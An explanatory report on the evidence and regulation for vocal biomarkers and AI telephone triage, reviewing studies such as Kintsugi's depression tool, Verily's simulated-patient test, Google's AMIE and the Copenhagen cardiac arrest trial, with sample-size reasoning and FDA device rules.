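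Kalia, Boyer and colleagues (2025), in *Master protocols in vocal biomarker development to reduce variability and advance clinical precision*, recommend a Digital Medicine Society framework that divides validation into three stages. The examples here are invented.

| Stage | Question | Example for a heart failure tool |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the equipment capture the sound faithfully? | Play the same voice into several phones, in quiet and noisy rooms |
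| Analytical validation | Does the software measure the feature correctly and repeatably? | Record a person twice in ten minutes and compare the jitter |
| Clinical validation | Does the measurement track the disease? | Compare the scores of new patients with a doctor's examination |

Kalia and colleagues quote a review that found no speech measure that anyone had fully evaluated at all three stages.

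The first stage is easy to neglect because a recording can sound fine and still be unusable. In an analysis of 17,298 voice samples, compression into formats such as MP3 distorted jitter and shimmer. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues describe a more encouraging test by Awan and colleagues, in which phones and tablets changed the values of voice measures, but the values still correlated above 0.9 with those from laboratory equipment. That is good enough for ranking people but not for applying a fixed cut-off. If one phone adds the same amount to everybody's score, the ranking doesn't change, but many more people exceed the cut-off.

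At the second stage, the length of the recording matters. Another study that Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues describe found that a widely used index of voice quality needed about 50 words, or 20 seconds of speech, to be reliable. Many answers on a triage call are one word long, so a tool would have to combine several answers or ask an open question.

Passing the third stage shows that a score is associated with a disease, but not that patients do better when a clinician sees the score. Hardly anyone has tested whether they do. Krautz and colleagues cite a review of 308 prediction models in psychiatry, not all of them based on the voice. Researchers had formally assessed the potential clinical usefulness of only one of these models.

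### How a classifier learns the wrong thing

According to Krautz and colleagues, nearly 94% of published studies on depression in this field have fewer than 100 participants. A recording can yield hundreds of features, and with so few people, some will separate the sick from the healthy by chance. A classifier that relies on those features will fail on new people.

A larger sample doesn't help if the two groups' recordings differ for some reason other than illness. Suppose a developer records patients on a hospital tablet and healthy volunteers on their own phones. The classifier can score well by detecting which device was used. If most of the patients come from Sunderland and most of the volunteers from London, it can score well by recognising the accent, and it will then label a Sunderland speaker such as Mr Robson as ill even when he is well. The same can happen with language when patients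 and volunteers come from different countries.

The usual safeguard is to set aside some of the recordings and test the classifier on those. This catches patterns that arose by chance, but not reliance on the tablet or the accent, because the recordings set aside have the same flaw. Detecting that reliance requires recordings from another place, or a comparison of people who match in everything except the disease.

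### The COVID-19 episode

During the pandemic, many groups reported that software could detect COVID-19 from a cough or a few sentences of speech. *Generative AI and unstructured audio data for precision public health* (Anibal, Landa and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these projects. Many reached high accuracy on collections of recordings that left out people with other respiratory illnesses, so the software may have learned to recognise any sore throat or chesty cough. On one crowdsourced collection, the voice alone gave an area under the curve (AUC) of only 0.61. The AUC is the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen infected person higher than a randomly chosen uninfected one, so guessing gives 0.5.

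The most thorough test was part of the British government's response to the pandemic. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive for COVID-19 in a laboratory. When the researchers analysed the recordings as earlier studies had, the classifier's AUC was 0.846. When they compared infected and uninfected people who matched on symptoms and other recorded characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.619, which removed about two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Predictions based on reported symptoms were better than those based on audio.

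Matching on symptoms is fair, even though a cough is a real effect of the virus, because a service can find out about a cough by asking. Collecting audio is worthwhile only if it adds information to the answers. Any vocal biomarker proposed for a triage line should have to pass the same test, since callers are already asked about their symptoms.

Anibal and colleagues conclude that audio models brought no measurable benefit during the pandemic. Their own experiment used people's words instead. They transcribed 707 YouTube videos in which people described having COVID-19, had a language model summarise each account, and trained a classifier to tell whether the illness came before or after the Omicron variant appeared. The classifier's AUC was 0.823 with the summaries and 0.769 with a yes-or-no list of symptoms from the same videos. Everyone in the videos reported a positive test, so the experiment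 doesn't show whether software can detect COVID-19, but it suggests that a caller's own description contains detail that a checklist misses.

### Mild cognitive impairment

Mild cognitive impairment is a decline in memory or thinking that sometimes leads to dementia. *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* (Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood, 2025) reviewed 54 studies of speech and pooled their results where possible. Average sensitivity was 80% across 22 studies (95% confidence interval 71% to 90%), and average specificity was 77% across 15 (65% to 89%).

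These averages are less reliable than they look. Jafari and colleagues report no variation between the studies beyond what chance would produce, yet one study had a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 95%, while another had 85% and 59%. Jafari and colleagues calculated each study's uncertainty from the number of participants alone, which may have made the margins of error so wide that very different results seemed compatible. These two studies had only 14 and 13 patients. A much larger study, with 387 patients and 410 healthy participants, had an AUC of 0.744.

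Differences in age and sex may explain some of the best results. In a Cypriot study with an AUC of 0.91, the patients were 82.7 years old on average and the healthy participants 74.3. Women made up 40% of the patients and 63% of the healthy group. Unless the analysis corrected for these differences, a program that detected only age and sex from the voice would have done better than guessing.

Many of the studies also analyzed more than sound. Participants retold a story, described a picture or named as many animals as they could, and the software measured both what they remembered and how they paused. Someone calling about a rash does none of these tasks, so the accuracy from these studies can't be applied to that call.

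### Kintsugi's published results

Kintsugi's study is unusually large for the field. Mazur and colleagues, three of whom worked for the company and owned shares in it, recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media. Participants answered "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds on their own devices. They also filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more suggests moderate to severe depression. The researchers trained the tool on 10,442 people and tested it on 4,456 others.

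| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71.3% | 73.5% |
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% |
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| 60 and over | 63.4% | 86.8% |

The tool missed about four in ten of the men with high questionnaire scores. It seems to distinguish depressed from non-depressed people about as well in men as in women, because the sum of sensitivity and specificity is almost the same for both sexes. The tool probably gives men lower scores overall, so a single cut-off misses more depressed men and wrongly flags more women. Separate cut-offs for men and women might even out these errors.

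Several features of the study probably make the tool look more accurate than it is. The figures leave out the 920 people, about a fifth of the test group, for whom it gave no result. The researchers had already excluded 6,574 people, nearly a third of those otherwise eligible, because their audio files were invalid. They also describe only two sets of recordings for training, tuning and testing, so they may have chosen the cut-offs using the same people they used to measure accuracy.

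The reported positive predictive value was 69.3%, but just over 45% of the participants had high questionnaire scores. Mazur and colleagues put the prevalence of major depressive episodes in the United States at 8.6%. The value for any other prevalence follows from

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

At 10% prevalence, that is 0.0713 / (0.0713 + 0.2385), or 23%. The table gives the results for 1,000 people who receive a verdict, which would require recording about 1,260 people.

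| Prevalence | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 252 | 14 | 12% |
| 10% | 71 | 239 | 29 | 23% |
| 30% | 214 | 186 | 86 | 54% |

A service for the general public would probably be near the first two rows, where at least three in four alerts are false. A mental health clinic might be near the third.

A "correct" alert here means only that the person would score 10 or more on the questionnaire, which is itself sometimes wrong. Mazur and colleagues give the questionnaire a sensitivity and specificity of 88% each for depression. If the tool's errors are unrelated to the questionnaire's, the tool would have a sensitivity of about 66% and a specificity of 68% for depression. At 10% prevalence, its positive predictive value would then be 19%, compared with 45% for the questionnaire alone. As with COVID-19, asking people about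 their symptoms would work better than analysing their voices.

In *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, slides for an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, argued that only 4% of US primary care visits include any screening for depression, so even a tool that gave no result for 35% of patients would reach many more people. That is a fair argument for screening people who would otherwise never be asked, but it is weaker for a triage call, where someone is already asking questions.

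### The trial against a clinical interview

A comparison with a clinician's diagnosis would have been much stronger evidence. Kintsugi first ran a pilot with 132 people in California. *Kintsugi Voice Device Study*, a copy of the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists the pilot as complete. The main trial was to enrol up to 1,000 adults and compare the tool's output with the SCID-5, a structured interview that clinicians use to diagnose mental disorders.

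That trial began on 27 March 2025, with completion planned for October, according to WhichTrial's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*. A 2026 copy of the entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva still lists it as enrolling, though registry entries are often out of date. Chang's slides described the tool as validated in this trial but gave no sensitivity or specificity from it. Neither trial seems to have published accuracy results, so the only published accuracy figures for the tool are those comparing it with the questionnaire.

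The interview is also an imperfect standard. Chang's slides give it a kappa of 0.28, which apparently means that agreement between clinicians was closer to chance than to perfect. If clinicians disagree that much, even an excellent tool would look mediocre compared with one of them.

### Did Kintsugi apply to the FDA?

Kintsugi wanted to market the tool through De Novo, the FDA's route for new kinds of lower-risk device. The company closed in February 2026 without authorisation, and accounts conflict on whether it had applied. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, reports that the company ran out of money "waiting for its final submission", which leaves unclear whether it had already applied. Nico, in *4 Years in Limbo*, describes nearly four years of waiting for clearance, as if an application were pending. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics states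 in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market Without Burning Your Runway* (2026) that Kintsugi never filed, but gives no source.

The company's own documents support Innolitics. Chang's slides list four "pre-sub" meetings with the FDA, one a year from 2022 to 2025. Companies hold these consultations to improve their chances before they make a De Novo request (Al-Faruque, 2024, *CDRH officials say pre-submission meetings can improve odds for de novo requests*). The 2025 meeting was still about how to design studies of the tool's clinical usefulness, its precision and how people would use it. Nico also reports that Kintsugi had spent more than $16 million on the process and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish.

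The slides mention the company's "FDA De Novo submission", and Kintsugi writes in its closing statement that it "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which could suggest that it filed an application. But neither document gives a filing date or mentions a decision, and Kintsugi acknowledges in the closing statement that it may not have reached its goal. Kintsugi most likely spent four years preparing an application and closed before filing it. There is no sign that the FDA rejected the tool.

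Chang blamed the slow process and told Hart that much of the time went on teaching the regulator about AI. Government shutdowns caused further delay. But in 2025 the company was still designing its study of precision, meaning whether a tool gives the same answer twice. That study belongs to the second stage of validation, so the company had scientific work left to do as well as paperwork.

Kintsugi released its models for anyone to use. According to *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, the newer version was trained on recordings of about 35,000 people and uses only the acoustic properties of speech, not the words. That claim needs testing. The model is built on the speech recogniser Whisper, so its output could still depend on what someone says, even though it produces no transcript. The developers reduced this risk by asking people about neutral subjects such as hobbies.

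### What a triage call would do to such a tool

Chang's slides list triage among the uses of voice analysis. But the people in Kintsugi's studies differ from many people who call a triage line.

Mazur and colleagues describe the speech of depressed people as slower and more hesitant, with longer pauses. Mrs Hall's speech may have all of these features because of Parkinson's disease. According to its registry entry, the pilot excluded people with Parkinson's disease or a stroke because these disorders may give a false signal of depression. The main trial excluded them too. That makes sense in a first trial, but it means nobody knows how often the tool would wrongly flag Mrs Hall, or Mr Iqbal, whose slurring is a sign of a possible stroke.

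The hesitations of second-language speakers may also cause false alerts. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that depression appears differently across languages and cultures, and that the risk of errors is "reasonable". Outsiders can now check part of this with *dam-dataset*, which contains the newer model's scores for 15,147 recordings, along with each speaker's questionnaire results and preferred language. It has no audio and lists no diagnosis of dysarthria, so they can't use it to answer the question about Mrs Hall.

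According to the model's documentation, noise may make it less accurate, and it needs a single voice speaking English, preferably for 30 seconds. In Mr Robson's living room, the tool might analyse his daughter's voice or a newsreader's along with his. The training recordings come from people chatting about ordinary subjects. A frightened or breathless caller sounds different, and no published test shows whether that would raise or lower their score.

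Even a tool that overcame all these problems could not triage callers. A questionnaire score of 10 might justify an appointment next week, but the system would still have to ask whether the caller has taken an overdose this evening. The score can't show that, and a low score is no evidence against it.

A screening score could also mislead the nurse. Kintsugi's newer model rates anxiety as well as depression, and Mr Robson's halting speech might raise both scores. A nurse who saw "signs of anxiety" next to "tight chest" might consider a panic attack before a heart attack. It would be safer to keep the score off the nurse's screen during the call and send it to Mr Robson's doctor afterwards, if he has agreed to the analysis.

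## What validation studies of AI triage have tested and found

A health service needs evidence from people like its callers before it lets software triage them. The available studies range from tests on written cases to a randomised trial, and each type in the table tests something that the types above it do not.

| Type of study | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Whether the system picks the right urgency from a full description | Whether it could get that description from a caller |
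| Simulated conversations | Whether it asks the right questions | Whether it copes with real patients and their speech |
| Recorded calls | Whether it works on real speech | What happens when it influences the call |
| Supervised use | How real patients and staff respond to it | Rare errors, if the study is small |
| Randomised trials | Whether staff or patients do better with it than without it | Whether another service would get the same result |

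### Written cases

Many tests of AI triage, including the one of ChatGPT Health, use written cases rather than speech. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) tested a program that reads the short intake note a telephone nurse works from and chooses between an ambulance, the emergency department, an appointment and care at home. Its language model decides by picking a guideline from a commercial set that telephone nurses use and working through the guideline's questions. The program was 95% accurate, compared with 47% for a language model without the guidelines. On one subset of notes, over-triage fell from as much as 50% to at most 2%.

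These large gains support using fixed rules for the final decision. But if the correct answers also follow the guidelines, part of the gain comes from matching them, because a model without the guidelines can choose a defensible triage level and still be scored as wrong. The program also works from a note written by someone who has already listened to the patient, so if the note leaves out Mr Robson's breathlessness, the program cannot recover it.

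*Guideline-as-Oracle* (2026) describes an agent trained on artificial patients to handle calls about eye problems. Its developers drew on guidance from the American Academy of Ophthalmology to write a table of 70 rules that assign an urgency level to each type of complaint. The program that generates each artificial patient cites rules from this table, and the most urgent level among them is the correct answer. No independent clinician has validated the table, and the developers expanded it from 64 rules after analysing the benchmark. A high score would show that the agent follows the rules, but the rules themselves could still be unsafe.

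*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) proposes scoring more than the urgency level, including missing details, unclear wording, overconfidence and the quality of the handover to staff. On a triage line, a system could transfer Mr Robson at the right urgency but leave his breathlessness out of the summary, and a test of urgency alone would score the call as fully correct.

### Verily's simulated patients

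*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, 2026) tested the Personal Health Assistant from Verily, a health technology company, in simulated text conversations. All the researchers worked for Verily and held equity in it. They used a language model and a book of telephone protocols for nurses to create 800 cases, and kept 772 after removing duplicates and two patients under 18. Another program played each patient and revealed details only when the assistant asked. The study included no real patients or spoken conversations.

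The researchers assigned each case to five physicians, who rated its urgency without seeing the assistant's answer. Every case received at least three ratings. The researchers treated the most common rating as correct and generally resolved ties in favor of the more urgent level. The physicians read a full description of the patient, while the assistant had only the medical history and what it learned from the conversation. The assistant's errors therefore included those caused by failing to ask about a red flag.

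Verily set three limits in advance. To pass, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval had to be below the limit.

| Error | Cases with the error | Rate (95% confidence interval) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case rated lower | 28 of 406 | 6.9% (4.6% to 9.8%) | 5% | Failed |
| Non-urgent case rated as self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% (14.2% to 23.2%) | 15% | Failed |
| Non-urgent or self-care case rated higher | 40 of 364 | 11.0% (8.0% to 14.7%) | 30% | Passed |

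This is a strict test, because with 406 urgent cases the assistant could have under-triaged at most 11 (2.7%) and still passed. It under-triaged 28, recommending non-urgent care for 27 and management at home for one.

Most of these errors were in cases on which the physicians disagreed. When all the physicians rated a case as urgent, the assistant under-triaged 3 of 312 (1.0%). In the other 94 urgent cases, it under-triaged 25 (27%). The 6.9% therefore includes many cases without a clear right answer, although a cautious system should lean towards the more urgent level when physicians might disagree. The urgent under-triage rate also depended on whose judgment was used, ranging from 0% to 16% across individual reviewers.

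The over-triage rate would probably be higher on many real lines. The assistant raised the urgency of only 5.6% of the non-urgent cases, but it sent 39.0% of the self-care cases to a clinician. Only 59 of the 364 cases used to calculate the overall rate were self-care cases. At the same error rates, over-triage would be about 22% if half the cases were self-care, and just above the 30% limit if three-quarters were.

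The results apply to one fixed version of the assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. It received a fuller medical history than many services would have, which may have made it more accurate. The simulated patients were also easier to understand than many callers, because their recordings had no accents, slurred speech or background television.

### Recorded emergency calls

Recordings of emergency calls contain real speech, though not always the patient's. In the best-known research, Copenhagen's ambulance service tested software that recognises cardiac arrest. A patient in cardiac arrest can't speak, so the software relies on the words of a relative, a health worker or a passer-by.

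According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, one neural network in the system turned the call into text, and a classifier then judged the text without giving a reason for its prediction. *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* points out that the researchers didn't disclose the system's proprietary details, which makes their work hard for others to reproduce.

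The first large study was retrospective and covered 108,607 calls. Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, report that the software detected 84.1% of cardiac arrests, in a median of 44 seconds, while dispatchers detected 72.5%, in a median of 54 seconds. In another study, of 851 calls about cardiac arrest, the software recognised 36% of the arrests within the first minute and dispatchers recognised 25%.

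Saving ten seconds matters in a cardiac arrest because the dispatcher can start telling the caller how to do chest compressions sooner. But as in the Norwegian stroke study, the software analysed calls that had already ended. The results showed that it could have warned dispatchers about arrests they missed, but not whether they would have acted on the warnings.

### Google's AMIE in a clinic

AMIE, a conversational system from Google, has progressed to supervised testing with real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 adults use it before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. The patients typed their messages. A physician watched each conversation over a video link and could stop it for any of four reasons, such as a risk of harm or severe distress. Alphabet, Google's parent company,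 funded the study.

The supervising physicians never stopped a conversation, but they added something on three occasions: once to ask further questions to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct the date of an operation.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, with that diagnosis in the top three for 73 and first for 55. Three physicians established the final diagnosis from medical records eight weeks after the visit, without seeing AMIE's answers. Other physicians compared AMIE's plans with those of the patients' own clinicians. They found no significant difference in safety but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage, since they could examine the patient and had access to AMIE's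 transcript.

None of this tests emergency triage. Clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, and AMIE sent no participants to it. Brodeur and colleagues say that AMIE's ability to send real patients to emergency care safely remains unstudied. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, those whose main language wasn't English and anyone without a computer. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. The study was least likely to include patients like Mr Robson, who is 78 and has a tight chest.

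Two participants had to leave the study because the problem they wanted to discuss wasn't the one in their records and was on the exclusion list. A triage line will also get callers like this but can't turn them away.

### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the Copenhagen software, which is still the strongest design in this field. From September 2018 to December 2019, the software processed 169,049 live calls, updating its estimate every second. When it identified a possible arrest, a random number generator determined whether an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, and dispatchers could ignore the alert.

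The researchers took the correct answers from a national registry, which is a firmer standard than a panel's opinion. They analysed only confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had detected. The final sample was 654 calls, after they excluded repeat calls, calls from the police or forwarded from other services, arrests that happened in front of ambulance crews, and calls in which someone had already started resuscitation.

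| Outcome | With alerts (318 calls) | Without alerts (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the software worked as well as it had on recordings. Across all the calls it processed, it detected 85.0% of the arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Puticiu and colleagues write that the trial "further validated" live support. The trial did validate the software's accuracy, but it did not show that the software helped dispatchers.

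The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from alerts. The published counts give a 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition of about 1.6 percentage points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points.

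### Why the alerts changed so little

The software and the dispatchers mostly recognised the same cardiac arrests. Dispatchers missed 54 of the 654 in the analysis, and only 22 of those 54 were in the group with alerts. The alerts could therefore help less in practice than the software's higher overall sensitivity suggests.

Most alerts were also false. In the group with alerts, 2,122 of 2,581 (82%) came during calls where the registry had no confirmed arrest. A dispatcher who has seen four false alarms for every real one has some reason to trust their own judgement over an alert, especially when it comes without an explanation. A message such as "caller said he is making a snoring noise" might have been easier to act on, because the dispatcher could have checked it with a question.

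The alerts had little chance to help because they appeared about 20 seconds before the average dispatcher recognised the arrest, while the dispatcher was still asking questions. Without alerts, dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 22 seconds after the software had silently detected it. The two-second difference suggests that most dispatchers with an alert carried on as they would have without one.

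Blomberg and colleagues think more training would have helped. They also note that the same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so the dispatchers may have learned from the alerts to recognise arrests better without them. That would have hidden some of the alerts' benefit.

The trial couldn't show whether the software did any harm when it gave no alert, because the researchers randomised only calls in which it detected a possible arrest. The software missed about 15% of arrests, and a dispatcher who is used to alerts might be less suspicious when none appears.

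Software that triages callers by itself would act on the correct alerts that dispatchers ignore, but also on the false ones. If dispatchers had followed every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have raised the number of such dispatches by 2.7%. A service might well accept that increase for cardiac arrest, but similar increases for every dangerous condition would add up.

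No later randomised trial of live alerts for cardiac arrest seems to have appeared. For *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Silva, Pretto and colleagues (2026) searched for research up to June 2025 and included only three studies on recognising arrests or activating the emergency response, two of them by Blomberg's group. A newer trial may have appeared since then.

### Telephone systems already in use

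Companies have far more calls than researchers do, but their results are often about workload. A fall in calls reaching nurses is good for patients only if those who needed a nurse still got one.

*Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the North Carolina institute will introduce Sage, a voice agent from Ellipsis Health, at all eight of its sites. Sage collects information from callers and filters out requests that aren't clinical. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the proportion of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26% in a pilot, with a projected saving of 7,200 staff hours a year.

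These results measure workload. The count of calls that go "directly" to nurses may leave out callers who speak to the agent first, even though a nurse still has to handle those calls. Yesil warns that fewer calls don't mean safer decisions and gives the example of a slight fever, which can be a sign of a life-threatening infection in someone having chemotherapy. A patient who rings to move an appointment and mentions feeling a bit hot would be a good test of the agent, but the figures don't show how often it catches such a remark.

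Mukherjee and colleagues report Hippocratic AI's safety figures from more than 10 million real patient calls. They report that 99.9% of the calls were free of clinical error and that none contained an error that could have caused harm. Before release, more than 6,500 US clinicians tested the system in 306,965 interactions, and the final version gave correct advice in 99.58% of the interactions it handled. Nurses at the company reviewed the clinicians' concerns, and independent physicians judged the complex ones. Errors that the clinicians missed may never have reached the reviewers. Clinicians are also unusually easy callers, since they know which symptoms matter and aren't ill.

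The figures for live calls are hard to interpret without knowing how many callers needed urgent help. Between June and August 2025, the share of calls that the system passed to a person, immediately or for review within 24 hours, fell from 3.4% to 0.77%. The company gives an error rate of 0.07% for escalation, apparently as a share of all connected calls. At the lower escalation rate, 100,000 calls would include 770 escalations and 70 errors. If all 70 were missed escalations, the system would have missed 8% of the callers it should have passed on, despite an error rate of only 0.07% across all calls. The true share missed may be much lower, since some of the errors could be needless escalations.

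Few of these calls resemble Mr Robson's. They include appointment booking, health-plan questions, monitoring of chronic disease and invitations to cancer screening. Brodeur and colleagues say the company's agents are limited to low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis. In one screening campaign, Spanish speakers were more likely than English speakers to accept a test (18.2% against 7.1%). This is encouraging evidence that people will engage with an agent in their own language, but it doesn't show that the agent understands symptoms equally well in Spanish and English.

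Dora, an agent from the British company Ufonia, phones patients after cataract surgery. The patients and their speech are real, but the task is easier than general triage because the operation and the complications to ask about are already known. Ellis and colleagues used 21 calls of this kind to study transcription errors. Those calls can't be used to estimate how often the agent reassures someone who needs to be seen, and they aren't independent evidence because the researchers included Ufonia staff.

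### What an adequate study would need

An adequate study would use real callers on ordinary phones, speaking to the version of the software that the service plans to use. The developer should not change that version during the study, as Brodeur and colleagues did when they switched AMIE to a faster model halfway through. The results should include every call, even those in which the caller hangs up, the model refuses to answer or the speech recogniser produces nothing. Kintsugi's researchers could leave out people with invalid audio files, but a triage line has to deal with bad audio.

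The study's main result should be the miss rate, the share of emergencies that the system fails to escalate. Suppose the true miss rate is m and the study includes n emergencies. The chance of seeing no misses at all is (1 − m)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of m or higher with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m), or roughly 3/m.

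A study with no misses would therefore need 59 emergencies to rule out a miss rate of 5%, 149 to rule out 2% and 299 to rule out 1%. By the same formula, AMIE's 100 conversations without a safety stop are compatible with a true stop rate of almost 3%.

Even a good system will miss some cases, so planning for no misses is unrealistic. The next table shows how likely a system with a true miss rate of 2% would be to pass a limit of 5%. Verily used the same limit for urgent cases, but with a slightly stricter statistical test.

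| Emergencies in the study | Misses allowed | Chance that the system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 208 | 5 | 76% |
| 336 | 10 | 92% |

A sensible minimum for a validation study would be about 336 emergencies. If one call in ten is an emergency, the study would need about 3,400 calls. To include 336 cardiac arrests at the rate in the Copenhagen trial (1,110 in 169,049 calls), it would need about 51,000 calls.

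A system can perform well overall and still serve one group of callers badly. If a tenth of the 336 emergencies, about 34, involve callers with a particular accent, the true miss rate for those callers could be as high as 8% even if the system misses none of the 34. Researchers need about 336 emergencies for each accent to make the same claim about it as about callers overall.

For speech disorders, waiting for enough calls is impractical. Alsayegh and Masood cite an estimate that about 170 in every 100,000 people have dysarthria. If people with dysarthria call as often as everyone else and a tenth of their calls are emergencies, collecting 336 emergencies would take about two million calls in total. People with Parkinson's disease or a previous stroke probably call more often, but researchers would still have to recruit through clinics and patient groups and combine data from several services.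 Researchers should report results for people with long-standing slurring, like Mrs Hall, separately from those for people with new slurring, like Mr Iqbal, because the right decision may differ.

Noise and distress vary from call to call, so someone has to label each recording for both. Trained listeners could do this without knowing the system's decision or the patient's outcome. The software's own noise measurement isn't enough, since it may treat sound from a television as the caller's voice.

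The researchers also have to find out what happened to the callers whom the system told to wait, because the missed emergencies are among them. If there are 2,000 such callers, losing track of 1% would leave 20 people with unknown outcomes, twice the number of misses that the study allows. Phoning them isn't enough, because someone who doesn't answer may be in hospital or dead. The study should link calls to ambulance, hospital and death records for a day or two after the call for emergencies such as stroke, and for several weeks for slower conditions. Clinicians who don't know whether a person or the software took the call should then judge which emergencies were already detectable during it.

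Running the software silently alongside a nurse is a safe way to begin, but it tests only how the software interprets the nurse's questions and the caller's answers. Finding out whether it would have asked Mr Robson about his breathing requires letting it run the call itself. A nurse could listen and take over if necessary, with the software recording its decision before the nurse steps in.

A randomised trial should compare the software with the service's usual call-takers. If 2% of emergencies are missed in one group and 4% in the other, the trial would need about 1,140 emergencies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one call in ten is an emergency, that means about 23,000 calls in total, far fewer than the Copenhagen software processed in 16 months.

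## What regulators require of voice triage and vocal biomarkers

In the United States, the European Union and Britain, the first legal question about a voice product is whether it is a medical device. That depends mainly on what the maker intends the product to do, so the same speech recogniser can be part of a device on one telephone line and part of an unregulated booking service on another. The examples in the table are invented, and the last column gives their probable status under US law.

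| Product | What a caller or clinician might hear or read | Probable US position |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment booking | "Your doctor can see you on Tuesday at ten" | Not a device |
| Symptom triage | "Go to the emergency department now" | A device, though the regulator may not enforce the rules for simple versions |
| Wellness score | "Your voice sounds more strained than last week" | Usually left alone |
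| Diagnostic claim | "Your voice shows signs of heart failure" | A device that needs authorisation |

A product can move from one row to another during a call. Filtering out non-clinical requests, as the agent at the Duke cancer clinics does, becomes triage when a caller mentions a symptom and the software decides whether a nurse hears about it. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative tasks.

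### How a device reaches the US market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes to market for medical devices. Under 510(k), the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. If no such device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can request De Novo classification, which creates a new category. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

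A new vocal biomarker for a mental disorder would probably need De Novo classification. Gupta (2025), an FDA official, explains in the slides *FDA Perspective* that the agency has authorised few digital tools for diagnosing mental disorders, so a novel one may have no equivalent. The FDA can then attach special controls, such as clinical testing before release and a plan for managing performance afterwards. These controls apply to the whole category, and later makers can use the first product as their comparison in a 510(k). If the FDA required the first voice test for depression to report its accuracy in people with Parkinson's disease, later tests in the category would have to do the same.

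The authorised tools in Gupta's slides help clinicians assess attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and autism by analysing test responses, video, questionnaires or eye movements. All are for prescription use, and none replaces the clinician's diagnosis.

Companies also advertise "breakthrough" status, which the FDA grants to some promising devices for serious conditions. It gives the maker faster feedback and priority in review, but the product still has to pass that review before the FDA authorises it. MedTech Dive reports that several generative AI tools have this status, including two for interpreting chest X-rays and drafting reports.

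### Advice to clinicians and advice to patients

In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) guidance sets out how the agency reads that law. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software escapes the definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a system that measures the body.
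2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the reasons for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A system that advises Mr Robson directly fails the third condition because he isn't a health professional. The distinction makes sense because a nurse who reads "possible heart attack: tight chest, breathless, aged 78" can check each item against what she has heard and knows, while Mr Robson can't easily tell whether the software has weighed his symptoms correctly.

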